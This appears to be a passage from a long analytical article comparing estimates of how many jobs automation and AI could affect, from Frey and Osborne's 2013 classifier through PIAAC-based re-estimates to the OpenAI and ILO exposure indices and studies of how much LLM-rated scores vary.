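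Coelli and Borland's strongest objection concerns dexterity, one of the three bottlenecks. If dexterity protects jobs from automation, occupations that need more of it should have lower scores. In Frey and Osborne's results, however, the average manual dexterity rating is 22 in the low-risk group, 34 in the medium-risk group and 36 in the high-risk group. Coelli and Borland found no clear relationship between the dexterity ratings and the hand labels, and a positive one with the final scores. Jobs that need skilled hands tend to need less originality and persuasion, and the model apparently gave those ratings more weight. Simpler models did not remove the problem, so Coelli and Borland blame the labels more than the classifier.

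Perkio's results support the same conclusion. Perkio kept the 70 labels but tested 67 O\*NET ratings. Originality alone gave an AUC of 0.88, slightly better than the 0.87 that Perkio obtained with Frey and Osborne's nine ratings. Finger dexterity and cramped work space each scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing, and manual dexterity scored 0.55.

The best combination by Perkio's preferred measure of fit was originality with service orientation (actively looking for ways to help people). Adding more ratings made the fit worse, partly because 70 examples are too few to learn the interactions among many ratings. The choice also depends on the measure used. Originality with gross body coordination had an AUC of 0.94, higher than that of Frey and Osborne's own model, but did badly on Perkio's preferred measure.

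Changing the ratings moved some occupations a long way:

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne (nine ratings) | Perkio (originality and service orientation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Cashiers | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Accountants and auditors | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Waiters | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Retail salespersons | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Mathematicians | 0.05 | 0.48 |

Perkio's probabilities are not necessarily better. The project studied which ratings matter, used a simpler approximation, and put mathematicians near 0.5 mainly because few labelled occupations resemble them. But retail sales is one of the largest occupations in the United States, and its score falls from well above the cut-off to about 0.3 even though the labels are the same. The 47% estimate depends on such scores, so it is much less certain than such a precise figure suggests.

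### Frey and Osborne's later accounts

In 2018 Osborne and Frey wrote that their study "wasn't even a prediction". It estimated how many jobs the technology could automate, and left out wages, regulation, public resistance and everything else that affects whether firms do so. They compared the 47% with farming, which employed over 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. People lost those jobs over several generations, and most of their descendants found other work.

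The 2013 paper mostly supports this account, except for its remark that computers were likely to replace the high-scoring occupations relatively soon. In 2020 Frey told the British magazine New Statesman that the estimate was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Frey and Osborne revisited their bottlenecks in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They conceded that language models can do many things that used to require human social intelligence, at least in text. They expected call-centre operators, telemarketers and travel agents to vanish, though the 2013 classifier had given travel agents a score of only 0.10. They thought relationships built in person would remain with people, because trust and physical presence matter there.

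They saw a similar split in creative work. They thought generative AI could recombine existing styles very well, but doubted that it could produce a radical break, such as Marcel Duchamp's decision to exhibit a urinal as art. They also suggested, wrongly, that language models might already be close to their limits. By 2026, models were far more capable than GPT-4, and researchers were scoring jobs against agents that plan and carry out long office tasks.

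Frey and Osborne thought unstructured physical work was the bottleneck that had changed least. They argued that progress there usually comes from redesigning the work. Lamplighting, for example, was automated without a robot that could climb a ladder. They therefore now warn against judging a job by the share of its present tasks that machines can do, because that measure would have made lamplighters look safe.

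These changes undermine the 2013 ranking as well as its total. Originality separated the safe jobs from the risky ones better than any other rating, and dexterity hardly separated them at all. Writers, graphic designers and application developers all scored below 0.1, while roofers scored 0.90 and carpet installers 0.87. Language models have since become good at much of the first group's work, while roofers still work with irregular materials in awkward places. If experts labelled the same 70 occupations today, the ranking would probably be very different.

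## Estimates from workers' own reports of their tasks

Frey and Osborne's classifier gives every bookkeeper the same score, whatever tasks each one does. In 2016 Arntz and colleagues estimated a separate score for each worker in 21 OECD countries. Two years later Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini did the same for 32 countries with a different model. Both teams used workers' answers in PIAAC to work out how the existing scores or labels for occupations relate to the tasks people report, then used that relationship to predict a score for each person. Neither team had experts judge individual jobs. A bookkeeper who often persuades people gets a lower score because occupations that involve persuasion tend to have lower scores.

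### Matching scores to workers

Arntz and colleagues first had to match Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the Americans in PIAAC. The probabilities are for detailed US occupations, but the survey file had only two-digit ISCO codes. For example, an American with code 51, for personal service workers, could be a waiter (0.94), a barber (0.80) or a hairdresser (0.11). The team dealt with this ambiguity in four steps.

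1. They copied each worker's record once for every score that the worker's code could stand for, and gave the copies equal weight.
2. They fitted a regression that predicts the score from the worker's tasks and other characteristics.
3. They compared each copy's score with the prediction for that worker, and gave more weight to the copies that came closer.
4. They fitted the regression again with the new weights, and repeated the process until the weights stopped changing.

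The formula for the weight of worker i's copy j is:

w_ij = φ(ŷ_i − y_ij) / Σ_k φ(ŷ_i − y_ik)

Here y_ij is the copy's score, ŷ_i is the prediction for the worker, and φ is the standard normal density, or bell curve. Suppose the regression predicts 0.40 for the personal service worker. The waiter, barber and hairdresser copies would get weights of 31%, 34% and 35%. The hairdresser's score is closest to the prediction, but its weight is only slightly larger because scores run from 0 to 1, and the bell curve is nearly flat over such short distances. If Arntz and colleagues applied the formula as printed, the regression was fitted mostly to the average scores of broad groups, which are seldom extreme.

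PIAAC records how often people do each task, which Arntz and colleagues converted into shares of working time. They counted a task done less than once a month as 1/30 and a task done less than once a week as 1/7, then divided each number by the worker's total. This treats frequency as duration, so a five-minute daily task counts for more than a task that takes all of every Friday.

The regression includes 25 of these task measures. For a given share of the worker's time, presenting, reading books, influencing people and programming lower the score the most. Selling raises it the most, followed by working with the fingers or hands. Some of these results fit poorly with Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks. Negotiating has no clear effect, and skilled use of the hands raises the score, a problem Coelli and Borland also found in the original results. The regression also includes age, sex, education,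 test scores, income and the type of employer, so two people who report identical tasks can get different scores if only one of them has a degree.

In the United States, 9% of workers scored at least 0.7, the cut-off that Frey and Osborne had used. Most scores that had been close to 0 or 1 moved towards the middle. To show why, Arntz and colleagues used another American survey with more detailed occupation codes. Bookkeeping clerks score 0.98 in Frey and Osborne's results, but only 24% of them do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, who score 0.92, the share is 4%.

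### Differences among the 21 countries

Arntz and colleagues then applied the American coefficients to workers in the other countries. The share at high risk averaged 9% and ranged from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Austria, Germany and Spain.

The study estimates how much of each country's gap with the United States in the share of automatable jobs would remain if the country had the American mix of industries, occupations or education levels. The mix of occupations explains little. Austria's share is 3.2 percentage points above the American one, and differences between Austrians and Americans in the same occupations account for all of that. Education matters more. Austrians do less automatable work than Americans with the same education, which by itself would put Austria's share 2.2 points below the American one, but more Austrians have low or medium qualifications, which adds 5.5 points.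 Korea's share is lowered both because Koreans do less automatable work than Americans at each level of education and because more of them have the qualifications that go with less automatable work.

Arntz and colleagues suggest two reasons why people in similar jobs do different tasks. The first is how workplaces are organised. Jobs in the United States and Britain involve more communication than jobs in Italy and Germany, and countries with more communication tend to have a smaller share of workers at high risk. The second is past investment in information technology. Countries that have spent heavily on it also have a smaller share of workers at high risk, perhaps because they have already automated the tasks that were easiest to automate. If so, a high share would mean that a country has more automation still to do.

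Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is partly circular. The scores come from how much people say they influence others, give presentations and train others, so a country where people report less of this will usually have a higher estimated share of jobs that machines could do. The regression also includes internet use and programming at work, which should be more common where firms have invested in computers.

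### Back to the 70 labels

Arntz and colleagues fitted their regression to probabilities that a model had produced. Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, instead used the experts' original 70 yes-or-no labels. For this they needed a country with detailed occupation codes and many workers in the labelled occupations. They chose Canada because its sample has four-digit codes, according to Quintini's (2019) conference presentation of the work, *Automation, Skills Use and Training*. Canada's sample is also the largest in the survey, with more than 26,000 people, compared with about 5,000 in a typical country.

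*Who is at risk of automation?* (Temizel, 2020), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reconstructs Nedelkoska and Quintini's procedure. They matched the labelled occupations to ISCO categories by hand and found no match for seven, including dishwashers and paralegals. They then gave every Canadian respondent in a matched occupation that occupation's label, which produced 4,656 labelled workers, and used logistic regression to predict the label from ten questions. One question covers skilled use of the hands or fingers, two cover solving simple and complex problems, and the other seven cover teaching, advising, planning for others, sharing information, negotiating, influencing and selling. They left out education, income and sex, so only a worker's reported tasks affect the score.

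PIAAC has no question about working in cramped spaces, and none about caring for others, which Frey and Osborne considered a bottleneck. Temizel expects the missing question on caring to matter most in healthcare and services. A care assistant who spends all day washing and feeding patients may report little persuading or planning, and could get a high score as a result.

Nedelkoska and Quintini gave about 14% of jobs a score above 0.7. That share ranged from 6% in Norway to 33% in Slovakia, and was close to Slovakia's in Lithuania, Greece and Turkey, according to *Labour* (2018), a report on the study by the Italian news agency ANSA. The median job scored 0.48, and the median Slovak job 0.62. A further 32% of jobs scored between 0.5 and 0.7, according to bne IntelliNews' *Slovak workers most likely to be replaced by robots, says OECD study*. Nedelkoska and Quintini expected machines to take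 over a substantial share of the tasks in these jobs and change the skills required, but not to replace the whole job.

Industry explains less of the spread between countries than news reports implied when they linked Slovakia's result to its large car industry. When Quintini compared the other countries with Canada, the mix of industries accounted for 30% of the differences and the tasks people do within industries for 70%. A comparison by occupation split the differences about equally between the mix of occupations and the tasks within them. In Korea, for example, about 30% of jobs are in manufacturing, compared with 9% in Canada, yet Korean jobs are on average harder to automate, according to the Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018). The report suggests that Korean employers may be better at combining routine tasks with social or creative ones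 in the same job.

### Why the figures are 47%, 14% and 9%

The three figures refer to different groups of countries, so the United States offers a fairer comparison.

| Estimate | What gets a score | What the model learned from | United States | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frey and Osborne (2013) | Occupations | 70 expert labels | 47% | – |
| Arntz and colleagues (2016) | Individual workers | Frey and Osborne's probabilities | 9% | 9% of workers in 21 countries |
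| Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) | Individual workers | 70 expert labels | 10% | 14% of jobs in 32 countries |

Returning to the original labels changed the American figure by only one percentage point. The gap between 14% and 9% therefore comes from other countries. Nedelkoska and Quintini included Greece, Lithuania and Turkey, which have high shares and were not among the 21 countries in the earlier study. They also got much higher results for some countries in both studies, especially Slovakia, where Arntz and colleagues had found 11%.

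The larger gap, from 47% to 9%, is harder to explain. In *Revisiting the risk of automation*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) tried to isolate the effect of letting tasks vary between workers in the same occupation. With everything else equal, this lowered the American share from 38% to 9%, which accounts for 29 of the 38 points in the gap, or about three-quarters. The other nine points come from other differences in data and method. Policy Network, a think tank, attributes the drop to workers specialising in different parts of their occupation that machines cannot do.

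However, a statistical effect could produce much of the same drop. Suppose 100 workers give identical answers in PIAAC, and 60 of them are in occupations that score 0.95 while 40 are in occupations that score 0.05. A regression can give them only one prediction, which will be close to their average score of 0.59. Sixty of these workers are at high risk according to their occupation scores, but none are according to the regression, because its prediction is below the cut-off of 0.7. To reach the cut-off, about 72% of the workers who give the same answers would have to be in the high-scoring occupations. The worse the survey questions predict the scores, the more the predictions cluster around the average and the fewer workers remain above the cut-off.

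This would happen even if all bookkeepers did exactly the same work but the survey had no questions about the tasks that make bookkeeping easy to automate. Answers to PIAAC's questions do seem to predict the labels less well than O\*NET's ratings do. Frey and Osborne's classifier had an AUC of 0.894, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Temizel reports 0.74 for the model trained on Canadian workers.

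For *The Future of Employment Revisited*, Hanno Lorenz, Fabian Stephany and Jan Kluge used new labels to test how the choice of model affects the estimates. They asked 35 Austrian experts whether algorithms or robots would take over a significant part of each of 99 common occupations within ten years. More than half of those who answered said yes for 37 occupations, but more than 70% said yes for only 18. A model trained on majority verdicts therefore starts with about twice as many clearly automatable occupations as one trained on the average opinion. When the researchers combined the labels with individual workers' answers in PIAAC, models with a yes-or-no outcome classified far more jobs as at risk than models with a fractional outcome, like the one Arntz and colleagues used.

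That cannot be the whole explanation, because Nedelkoska and Quintini also used yes-or-no labels and still got 10% for the United States. How cleanly the workers' answers separate the two labels probably matters more. Nedelkoska and Quintini had only ten questions, and they gave everyone in an occupation the same label, including workers whose answers were very different from their colleagues'.

A regression like the one Arntz and colleagues used pulls predictions towards the middle, but it leaves their average about equal to the average of the scores it was fitted to. The average prediction for American workers is 0.38. In Frey and Osborne's results, 47% of workers score above 0.7 and another 19% between 0.3 and 0.7, so the average has to be at least 0.39. If typical scores in the high, medium and low groups were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, it would be 0.55. The Americans in PIAAC must therefore have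 started with lower scores than Frey and Osborne's workforce, before the regression accounted for differences in their tasks. The copying step is one likely cause, because it initially gives a rare occupation as much weight as a common one with the same code. It might also explain why the 2017 comparison starts from 38% instead of 47%.

Workers in the same occupation do differ in how easily machines could do their tasks. In *Training, Automation, and Wages*, Falck, Guo and colleagues (2024) scored more than 90,000 workers in 37 countries. Each worker's score is a weighted share of the tasks that worker reports, with weights that reflect how easily machines can do each task according to Frey and Osborne's results. The method does not fit a regression to the labels. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.167 within two-digit occupations and 0.169 within the narrower four-digit ones, so broad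 categories do not cause the variation. Some of it must still come from workers who describe the same work differently.

The results also suggest that averaging over tasks would leave few workers above 0.7, whatever the statistical model, since few people do only automatable tasks or only tasks that machines cannot do. The mean score is 0.46 and the overall standard deviation is about 0.19. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly one worker in ten would be above 0.7, close to the 9% and 14% from the regressions.

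So variation in tasks between workers accounts for at most 29 of the 38 points. The published results do not show how many of those 29 reflect real differences in work rather than weak prediction. *The Future of Employment Revisited* attributes a significant share of the differences between such studies to the choice of model, in addition to the variation in tasks. But the Austrian experts answered a different question about a different set of occupations, so their answers do not show how large that share is for the United States.

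### The case for each approach

Osborne and Frey defend scoring whole occupations mainly by arguing that firms can standardise the work to suit a machine. The figures on bookkeepers and salespeople are weaker evidence against this than they first appear, because contact with people does not protect a job if the contact only supports tasks that a machine could do. For example, a bookkeeper may meet colleagues mainly to sort out missing invoices, and if software handled the invoices, there would be less need for the meetings.

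Arntz and colleagues can reply that technology has mostly changed what people do within occupations. They cite German evidence that the adjustment to computers came mostly from new mixes of tasks in existing jobs and less from shifts between occupations. An estimate with one score per occupation cannot show which workers have already moved to tasks that computers do badly. It also tends to overstate how many people now have jobs made up almost entirely of automatable work, which is what most readers take "at high risk" to mean.

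Nedelkoska and Quintini have the better claim to be updating Frey and Osborne's study, since they used the experts' own labels, finer codes and questions chosen to match the bottlenecks. They also tried the method on national surveys from Germany and the United Kingdom. *Determinants of Automation Risk in the EU Labour Market* (Pouliakas, 2018) applied a related method to the European skills and jobs survey instead of PIAAC. Its estimate was about 14% of EU jobs, according to *Automation, work and skills*, a page from Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training. This suggests that the low figures do not depend on PIAAC, but it is weak evidence on whether the labels were right, because these estimates all go back to the same 70 judgements.

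### Whether the coefficients hold in other countries

Arntz and colleagues assume that workers who do the same tasks have equally automatable jobs in every OECD country. This is reasonable for the technology itself, since what a machine can do does not depend on the country it is in, but it is harder to defend for the other variables in the regression. In the United States, people without a degree tend to be in occupations with high scores, so the regression raises the score of anyone without one. Austria and Germany train many skilled workers through apprenticeships, and a technician trained this way would get a higher score than an American graduate who reports the same tasks. This may be one reason why the two countries have some of the highest estimates, although Arntz and colleagues did not test it.

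Comparing the two studies gives a rough check on their country results. The figure of 13.5% for Canada is the OECD's.

| Country | Arntz and colleagues: share at high risk | Arntz and colleagues: median score | Nedelkoska and Quintini: share at high risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | 10% | 0.34 | 6% |
| United States | 9% | 0.35 | 10% |
| Canada | 9% | 0.37 | 13.5% |
| Slovakia | 11% | 0.48 | 33% |

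Norway's share of workers at high risk is slightly above average in one study and the lowest in the other. The medians are more consistent across the two studies. In Arntz and colleagues' results, Slovakia's median is the joint highest of the 21 countries, and Norway's is among the lower ones. The two studies' results are broadly consistent on which of these countries has more automatable work, and differ mainly in how many workers are above 0.7. The median is therefore a safer guide for comparing countries than the share at high risk.

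Canada's 9% is the least reliable number in the table because the Canadian data file lacked some of the variables in the American regression. Statistics Canada later published its own estimate in *Automation and Job Transformation in Canada* (Frenette and Frank, 2020). Job Market Monitor's *Automation in Canada* (2020) reports the results as 10.6% of workers at high risk in 2016 and 29.1% at moderate risk. The 10.6% falls between the two international figures for high risk.

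Temizel tested more directly whether the choice of training country matters by fitting Nedelkoska and Quintini's type of model to workers in New Zealand, Poland and the United Kingdom instead of Canada. The thesis also used an official crosswalk instead of the hand-made one, and added questions about presenting and cooperating. The share at high risk was again about 14% across 33 countries and 10% in the United States, so the overall figure evidently does not depend on fitting the model to Canadian workers.

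The same test gives less support to using one set of coefficients for every country. Models fitted to New Zealand and France separately had AUCs of 0.78 and 0.77, but a single model for both had 0.68, and one for all the usable countries had 0.66. If answers and labels were related in the same way everywhere, pooling the data should have lowered the AUC only slightly. People in different countries may do different work under the same job title, or mean different things when they say that they "influence" others. Part of the pattern is probably chance, since each test used only a quarter of the labelled workers, and adding Poland to New Zealand and the United Kingdom improved the result even though the model for Poland alone did poorly. A national average from these models is therefore more trustworthy for countries whose work resembles that of the training country.

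The coefficients also have to hold over time, and some have not. In Arntz and colleagues' regression, programming and writing articles are among the tasks that lower a worker's score the most, because in 2013 they were typical of occupations that machines could not take over. Language models now do both, so a programmer's low score from 2016 is a poor measure of the programmer's exposure today.

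## Scoring tasks for artificial intelligence

Frey and Osborne's labels record what experts thought machines could do in 2013, so researchers who wanted estimates for newer AI had to assess the technology again, which they have done in three main ways. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans linked AI applications to human abilities. Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks by how much time a language model could save. The ILO and NASK, a Polish state research institute, combined assessments from workers, experts and language models of how far generative AI could automate each task.

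According to the research brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), older measures gave high scores mostly to low-paid people in repetitive jobs, while measures of current AI give higher scores to analytical, administrative and managerial work.

### Linking AI applications to abilities

In *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Felten, Raj and Seamans started with ten applications that AI researchers were working on, including image recognition, translation, speech recognition, reading comprehension and strategy games. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid online jobs, whether each application was related to each of O\*NET's 52 abilities. If 80% of respondents linked translation to written comprehension, that pair got a value of 0.8. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten values:

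A_j = Σ_i x_ij

Here x_ij is the value for application i and ability j. The score for occupation k is a weighted average of these sums:

AIOE_k = Σ_j A_j L_jk I_jk / Σ_j L_jk I_jk

L_jk is the level of ability j that the occupation requires and I_jk is the ability's importance, both from O\*NET. Suppose an occupation needs only two abilities, written comprehension, with an exposure of 5.2, and arm-hand steadiness, with an exposure of 1.5. If the weight, level times importance, is 0.64 for comprehension and 0.16 for steadiness, the score is (5.2 × 0.64 + 1.5 × 0.16) / 0.80, or 4.46. Swapping the two weights lowers the score to 2.24.

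This method needs no judgements about particular jobs, so it covers every occupation that has ability ratings. Researchers can also change the applications and recalculate, as Felten and colleagues did for generative AI in 2023. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the ILO–NASK index, reports that this update did not greatly change which occupations were exposed.

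The formula gives written comprehension more weight for a judge than for a filing clerk because a judge needs a higher level of it. This tends to raise the judge's score, even though language models in 2021 were much further from reading like a judge than from reading like a clerk. Survey respondents also said only whether an application and an ability were related, which is a much weaker condition than a machine being able to do the work. The score is therefore a better guide to which occupations use the same abilities as AI than to how much of their work AI could do.

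### Rating tasks by the time a model could save

Eloundou and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, rated the work itself. Their rubric has three main classes:

- **E0, no exposure:** a language model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- **E1, direct exposure:** a model used through something like ChatGPT could cut the time by at least half, with no loss of quality.
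- **E2, exposure with extra software:** the model could not do this alone, but software built on top of it could.

Raters marked tasks that needed image capabilities separately, as E3, and the researchers then merged them with E2. Equal quality means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The researchers call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They chose it partly because raters could apply it easily, and partly because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. If a model cuts the time a task takes by 30%, the task does not count as exposed, though it would in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, which uses a 25% threshold.

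The researchers and contractors with experience of reviewing OpenAI's models mostly rated O\*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", usually without knowing which occupations an activity belonged to. One activity, carrying out sales and other financial transactions, covers both a casino cashier who cashes a customer's cheque and an online merchant who emails an order confirmation. Software can send the email much more easily than it can replace the cashier. The researchers collected more labels for specific tasks where the ratings differed widely.

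An early version of GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks, each paired with its occupation. The researchers had adjusted the model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of human labels, which explains some of the agreement between GPT-4 and people.

| What counts as exposed | Average task exposure, human raters | Average task exposure, GPT-4 | Same rating | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
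| E1 only | 0.15 | 0.14 | 80.8% | 0.22 |
| E1, plus half credit for E2 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 65.6% | 0.59 |
| E1 and E2 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 82.1% | 0.65 |

The 80.8% agreement on E1 is not far above the roughly 75% expected by chance. People and GPT-4 each rated only about one task in seven E1, so even random ratings at that rate would usually agree, mostly on tasks that neither rated E1. The averages and the agreement rate imply that GPT-4 gave an E1 to only about a third of the tasks that people had rated E1. Agreement was much further above chance on whether a model could help at all, with or without extra software. Those ratings matched on 82.1% of tasks, compared with about half expected by chance.

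People and GPT-4 gave similar ratings of which tasks language models might eventually speed up, but different ratings of what ChatGPT could do by itself. GPT-4's ratings also depended on the wording of the rubric. When the researchers gave it two versions, it put only 76% of tasks in the same class both times. Results for whole occupations are steadier because averaging across tasks cancels out some of the disagreements.

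The paper's best-known results come from counting each E2 task as half an exposed task. On that basis, 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. The 10% threshold is easy to reach, because an occupation meets it if software that nobody has built yet could speed up a fifth of its tasks, even if ChatGPT alone could speed up none.

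In the human ratings, 3% of workers have about half or more of their tasks exposed if only E1 counts, and up to 49% do if E2 counts in full. The version published in *Science* in 2024 gives similar figures, 1.8% and just over 46% of jobs.

Exposure generally rises with pay. O\*NET sorts occupations into five groups by how much education, training and experience they require. In the group that requires the least, no one works in an occupation with more than half its tasks exposed. The share is 35% in the second-highest group and 26% in the highest. Jobs that depend on programming and writing have higher exposure scores, while those that depend on science and critical thinking have lower ones.

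Six earlier measures, including Frey and Osborne's and one from Felten and colleagues, explain between 60% and 72% of the variation in the new scores when combined with wages. This overlap gives only limited reassurance, because the Felten and Eloundou scores both rely on O\*NET, as Yu notes in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026).

### The ILO's two indices

The ILO published its first index of exposure to generative AI in 2023. Its economists had GPT-4 score the tasks in ISCO-08 from 0, for a task AI could not automate, to 1, for a task it could do without a person. They sorted occupations by the mean and the spread of their task scores. Occupations with consistently high scores had "automation potential". Those with a low mean but some high-scoring tasks had "augmentation potential", because people would keep most of the work. The economists called the occupations in between "the big unknown".

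For the 2025 index, Gmyrek and colleagues first had GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 score all 29,753 tasks in the Polish classification. All three models gave clerical work the highest scores, but their scores for much of the other work differed. Gemini scored most tasks either below 0.25 or above 0.6, while the two GPT models used more of the scale. The researchers had no good way to decide which model was right, so they sought human input.

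Researchers drew a sample of 2,861 tasks that was representative of nine broad occupational groups, and surveyed 1,640 people employed in Poland. Each person saw 35 tasks from their own group and rated, from 0 to 100, how far generative AI could automate them. After removing "don't know" answers and the people who mostly gave them, the researchers had 52,558 ratings, or about 18 per task.

Asking workers helped less than one might expect with a weakness that Eloundou and colleagues admit in their own study, where the raters knew language models well but not necessarily the jobs. The groups are so broad that an engineer could have to judge how well AI could develop an actor's concept of a role. For 91.5% of the tasks, respondents did not report doing anything similar in their own work. Half of the respondents had never used generative AI, and another 26% used it only a few times a year. Frequent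 users gave higher scores.

Experts from the ILO, NASK and the Polish labour ministry then reviewed 608 of the tasks. The researchers chose experts on jobs rather than people who built AI, because they thought technologists tend to overrate technology. Coelli and Borland had the same suspicion about Frey and Osborne's experts. The reviewers saw the workers' average score for each task and could keep or change it, so their scores may be closer to the workers' than if they had not seen the average.

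GPT-4o and Gemini then acted as referees. The researchers gave them both scores, described one group as having practical knowledge of the work and the other as having more theoretical knowledge, and asked for a final score with reasons. These four tasks are among those where the experts changed the workers' scores most:

| Task | Workers | Experts | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welding with various methods and machines | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
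| Running a card game, including shuffling, dealing and paying out | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Keeping records of classes with children | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Estimating finances for a household budget | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The experts were surely right about welding, since generative AI produces text, images and sound, and cannot operate a torch. But the corrections show that the workers had less influence on the final index than the size of the survey suggests, particularly for manual tasks.

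The two referees' scores had a correlation of 0.96, much higher than the models' scores had without help, but each referee had seen the same pair of human scores, which limited how far they could differ. The researchers then had the models adjust the scores of the other 2,253 tasks in the sample, guided by similar tasks that the experts had reviewed.

The researchers used GPT-4o to score tasks outside the sample. As examples, they gave it the 50 highest-scoring tasks in the sample, the 50 lowest-scoring, and the 30 closest in meaning to the new task. On tasks held back for testing, its predictions were off by an average of 0.05 if experts had reviewed the task and 0.07 if they had not. The researchers also voted on 364 ISCO-08 tasks whose scores had changed a lot since 2023, and discussed the 64 on which they still disagreed.

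Gmyrek and colleagues then scored the occupations twice, once from the ISCO-08 tasks and once from the much longer Polish list. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.92, so the index does not depend much on which list is used. The correlation is only weak evidence that the scores are right, because the same model produced both sets from the same examples. They acknowledge that readers might question the exact scores. The experts reviewed only about 2% of the Polish tasks, and the model scored the rest based on their judgements.

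The final index sorts occupations into six categories by the mean (μ) of their task scores and the standard deviation (σ), which measures how widely an occupation's scores spread around its mean.

| Category | Rule | Typical pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient 4 | μ ≥ 0.6 and μ − σ ≥ 0.5 | Most tasks have high scores |
| Gradient 3 | 0.5 ≤ μ < 0.6 | Many tasks have high scores, but some do not |
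| Gradient 2 | 0.4 ≤ μ < 0.5 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 | A mixture of high and low scores |
| Gradient 1 | μ < 0.4 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 | Mostly low scores, with some high ones |
| Minimal exposure | μ < 0.5 and μ + σ > 0.4, but below the gradients | Mostly low scores, with some moderate ones |
| Not exposed | None of the above | Low scores throughout |

Two occupations with the same mean task score can fall into different categories. At a mean of 0.35, an occupation with a standard deviation of 0.20 is in Gradient 1, while one with a standard deviation of 0.04 is classed as not exposed. In the Gradient 1 occupation, AI could take over a few tasks and leave the rest to people. In *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek and colleagues therefore treat Gradients 1 and 2 as leaning towards augmentation.

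The printed rules also have a gap. An occupation with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.20 fits none of the gradients. Read literally, the rules would put it in the "not exposed" category, which cannot be the intention. Task scores vary less within occupations in the 2025 index than in the 2023 one, so the gap probably affects few occupations, if any.

The average occupation's score hardly changed between the two indices, from 0.30 to 0.29, but some occupations' scores changed a lot. Clerical jobs still score highest and make up most of the 13 occupations in Gradient 4, though their average scores fell. In 2023 GPT-4 had given scores of up to 0.9 to tasks such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments. After two years of using the tools, Gmyrek and colleagues thought these tasks still needed considerable human effort. Scores rose for web developers, database specialists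 and some financial occupations because models could now handle images, audio and video and carry out multi-step tasks.

The ILO's Gradient 4 contains 3.3% of the world's workers, compared with 2.3% in the old automation category. The ILO's scores are not comparable with those of Eloundou and colleagues. Under the Eloundou rubric, a task is fully exposed if a tool can halve the time it takes without extra software. The same task might get a middling ILO score because a person still has to do the other half.

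### How much depends on the rater

Language models helped produce both the Eloundou and the ILO scores, so it matters whether another model would have given similar answers. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, found the 3.6-fold difference in average exposure between three newer models that applied the 2023 rubric. Agreement was as low as 57%. Changing the rater also changed the estimated effect on employment, in one test from negative to positive but too small to distinguish from zero.

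*Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article from Northwestern University, Yin's employer, reports that the team compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 with the original GPT-4. Depending on the model, the estimated share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14% to 51%, and the share of occupations at high risk ranged from 3% to 51%. The models also ranked occupations very differently.

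Yin's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) uses the same 14% and 51% for the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". The university's version fits the paper better, since 51 is about 3.6 times 14. The 14% also matches GPT-4's average in 2023 when only E1 is counted. If the comparison is about E1, the models gave different scores for what a language model can do without extra software, which is also where the scores from people and GPT-4 agreed least.

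Progress in AI might explain part of the difference. The full 2023 rubric describes a model that can take in about 2,000 words and has no information about the past year unless the user supplies it. A newer model that scored tasks by its own abilities instead of this description would give higher scores. But scores also differed between GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, which all came out in 2025. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranked them much lower. The models' scores also differed for advertising managers and chief executives.

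An observation by Eloundou and colleagues may help explain why supervisors were among the jobs that divided the models most. In 2023, people and GPT-4 tended to get stuck on three kinds of task:

- meetings and negotiations, where a model helps only if several people change their habits
- decisions and counselling, where rules or customs call for a person's judgement or empathy
- tasks such as making reservations, which older software can already automate

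Supervisors and executives spend much of their time in meetings and making decisions. Two raters could agree completely about what a model can write or analyse and still disagree about whether it has sped up a negotiation. Some of the disagreement between raters is therefore probably about what "exposure" means, and better models will not remove it. Yin makes a similar point in the IZA article.

*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Eight models rated tasks from public-sector jobs, and the average agreement between pairs of models was 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers conventionally call this "substantial" agreement. The statistic, a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement on the absolute level of exposure was only moderate, however, and the largest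 differences came from different but defensible interpretations of the rubric. The study covers a narrower range of jobs, so it does not refute Yin and colleagues, but it suggests that their result may not apply to every set of tasks and instructions.

Yin and colleagues recommend that researchers report results from several models. Averaging these results makes the estimate depend less on any one model, but it cannot correct a mistake they all share. Yin and colleagues also object that using AI to measure AI's reach is circular. The objection is reasonable, but human raters have their own biases, as the Polish workers' scores for welding show.

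### How scores go out of date

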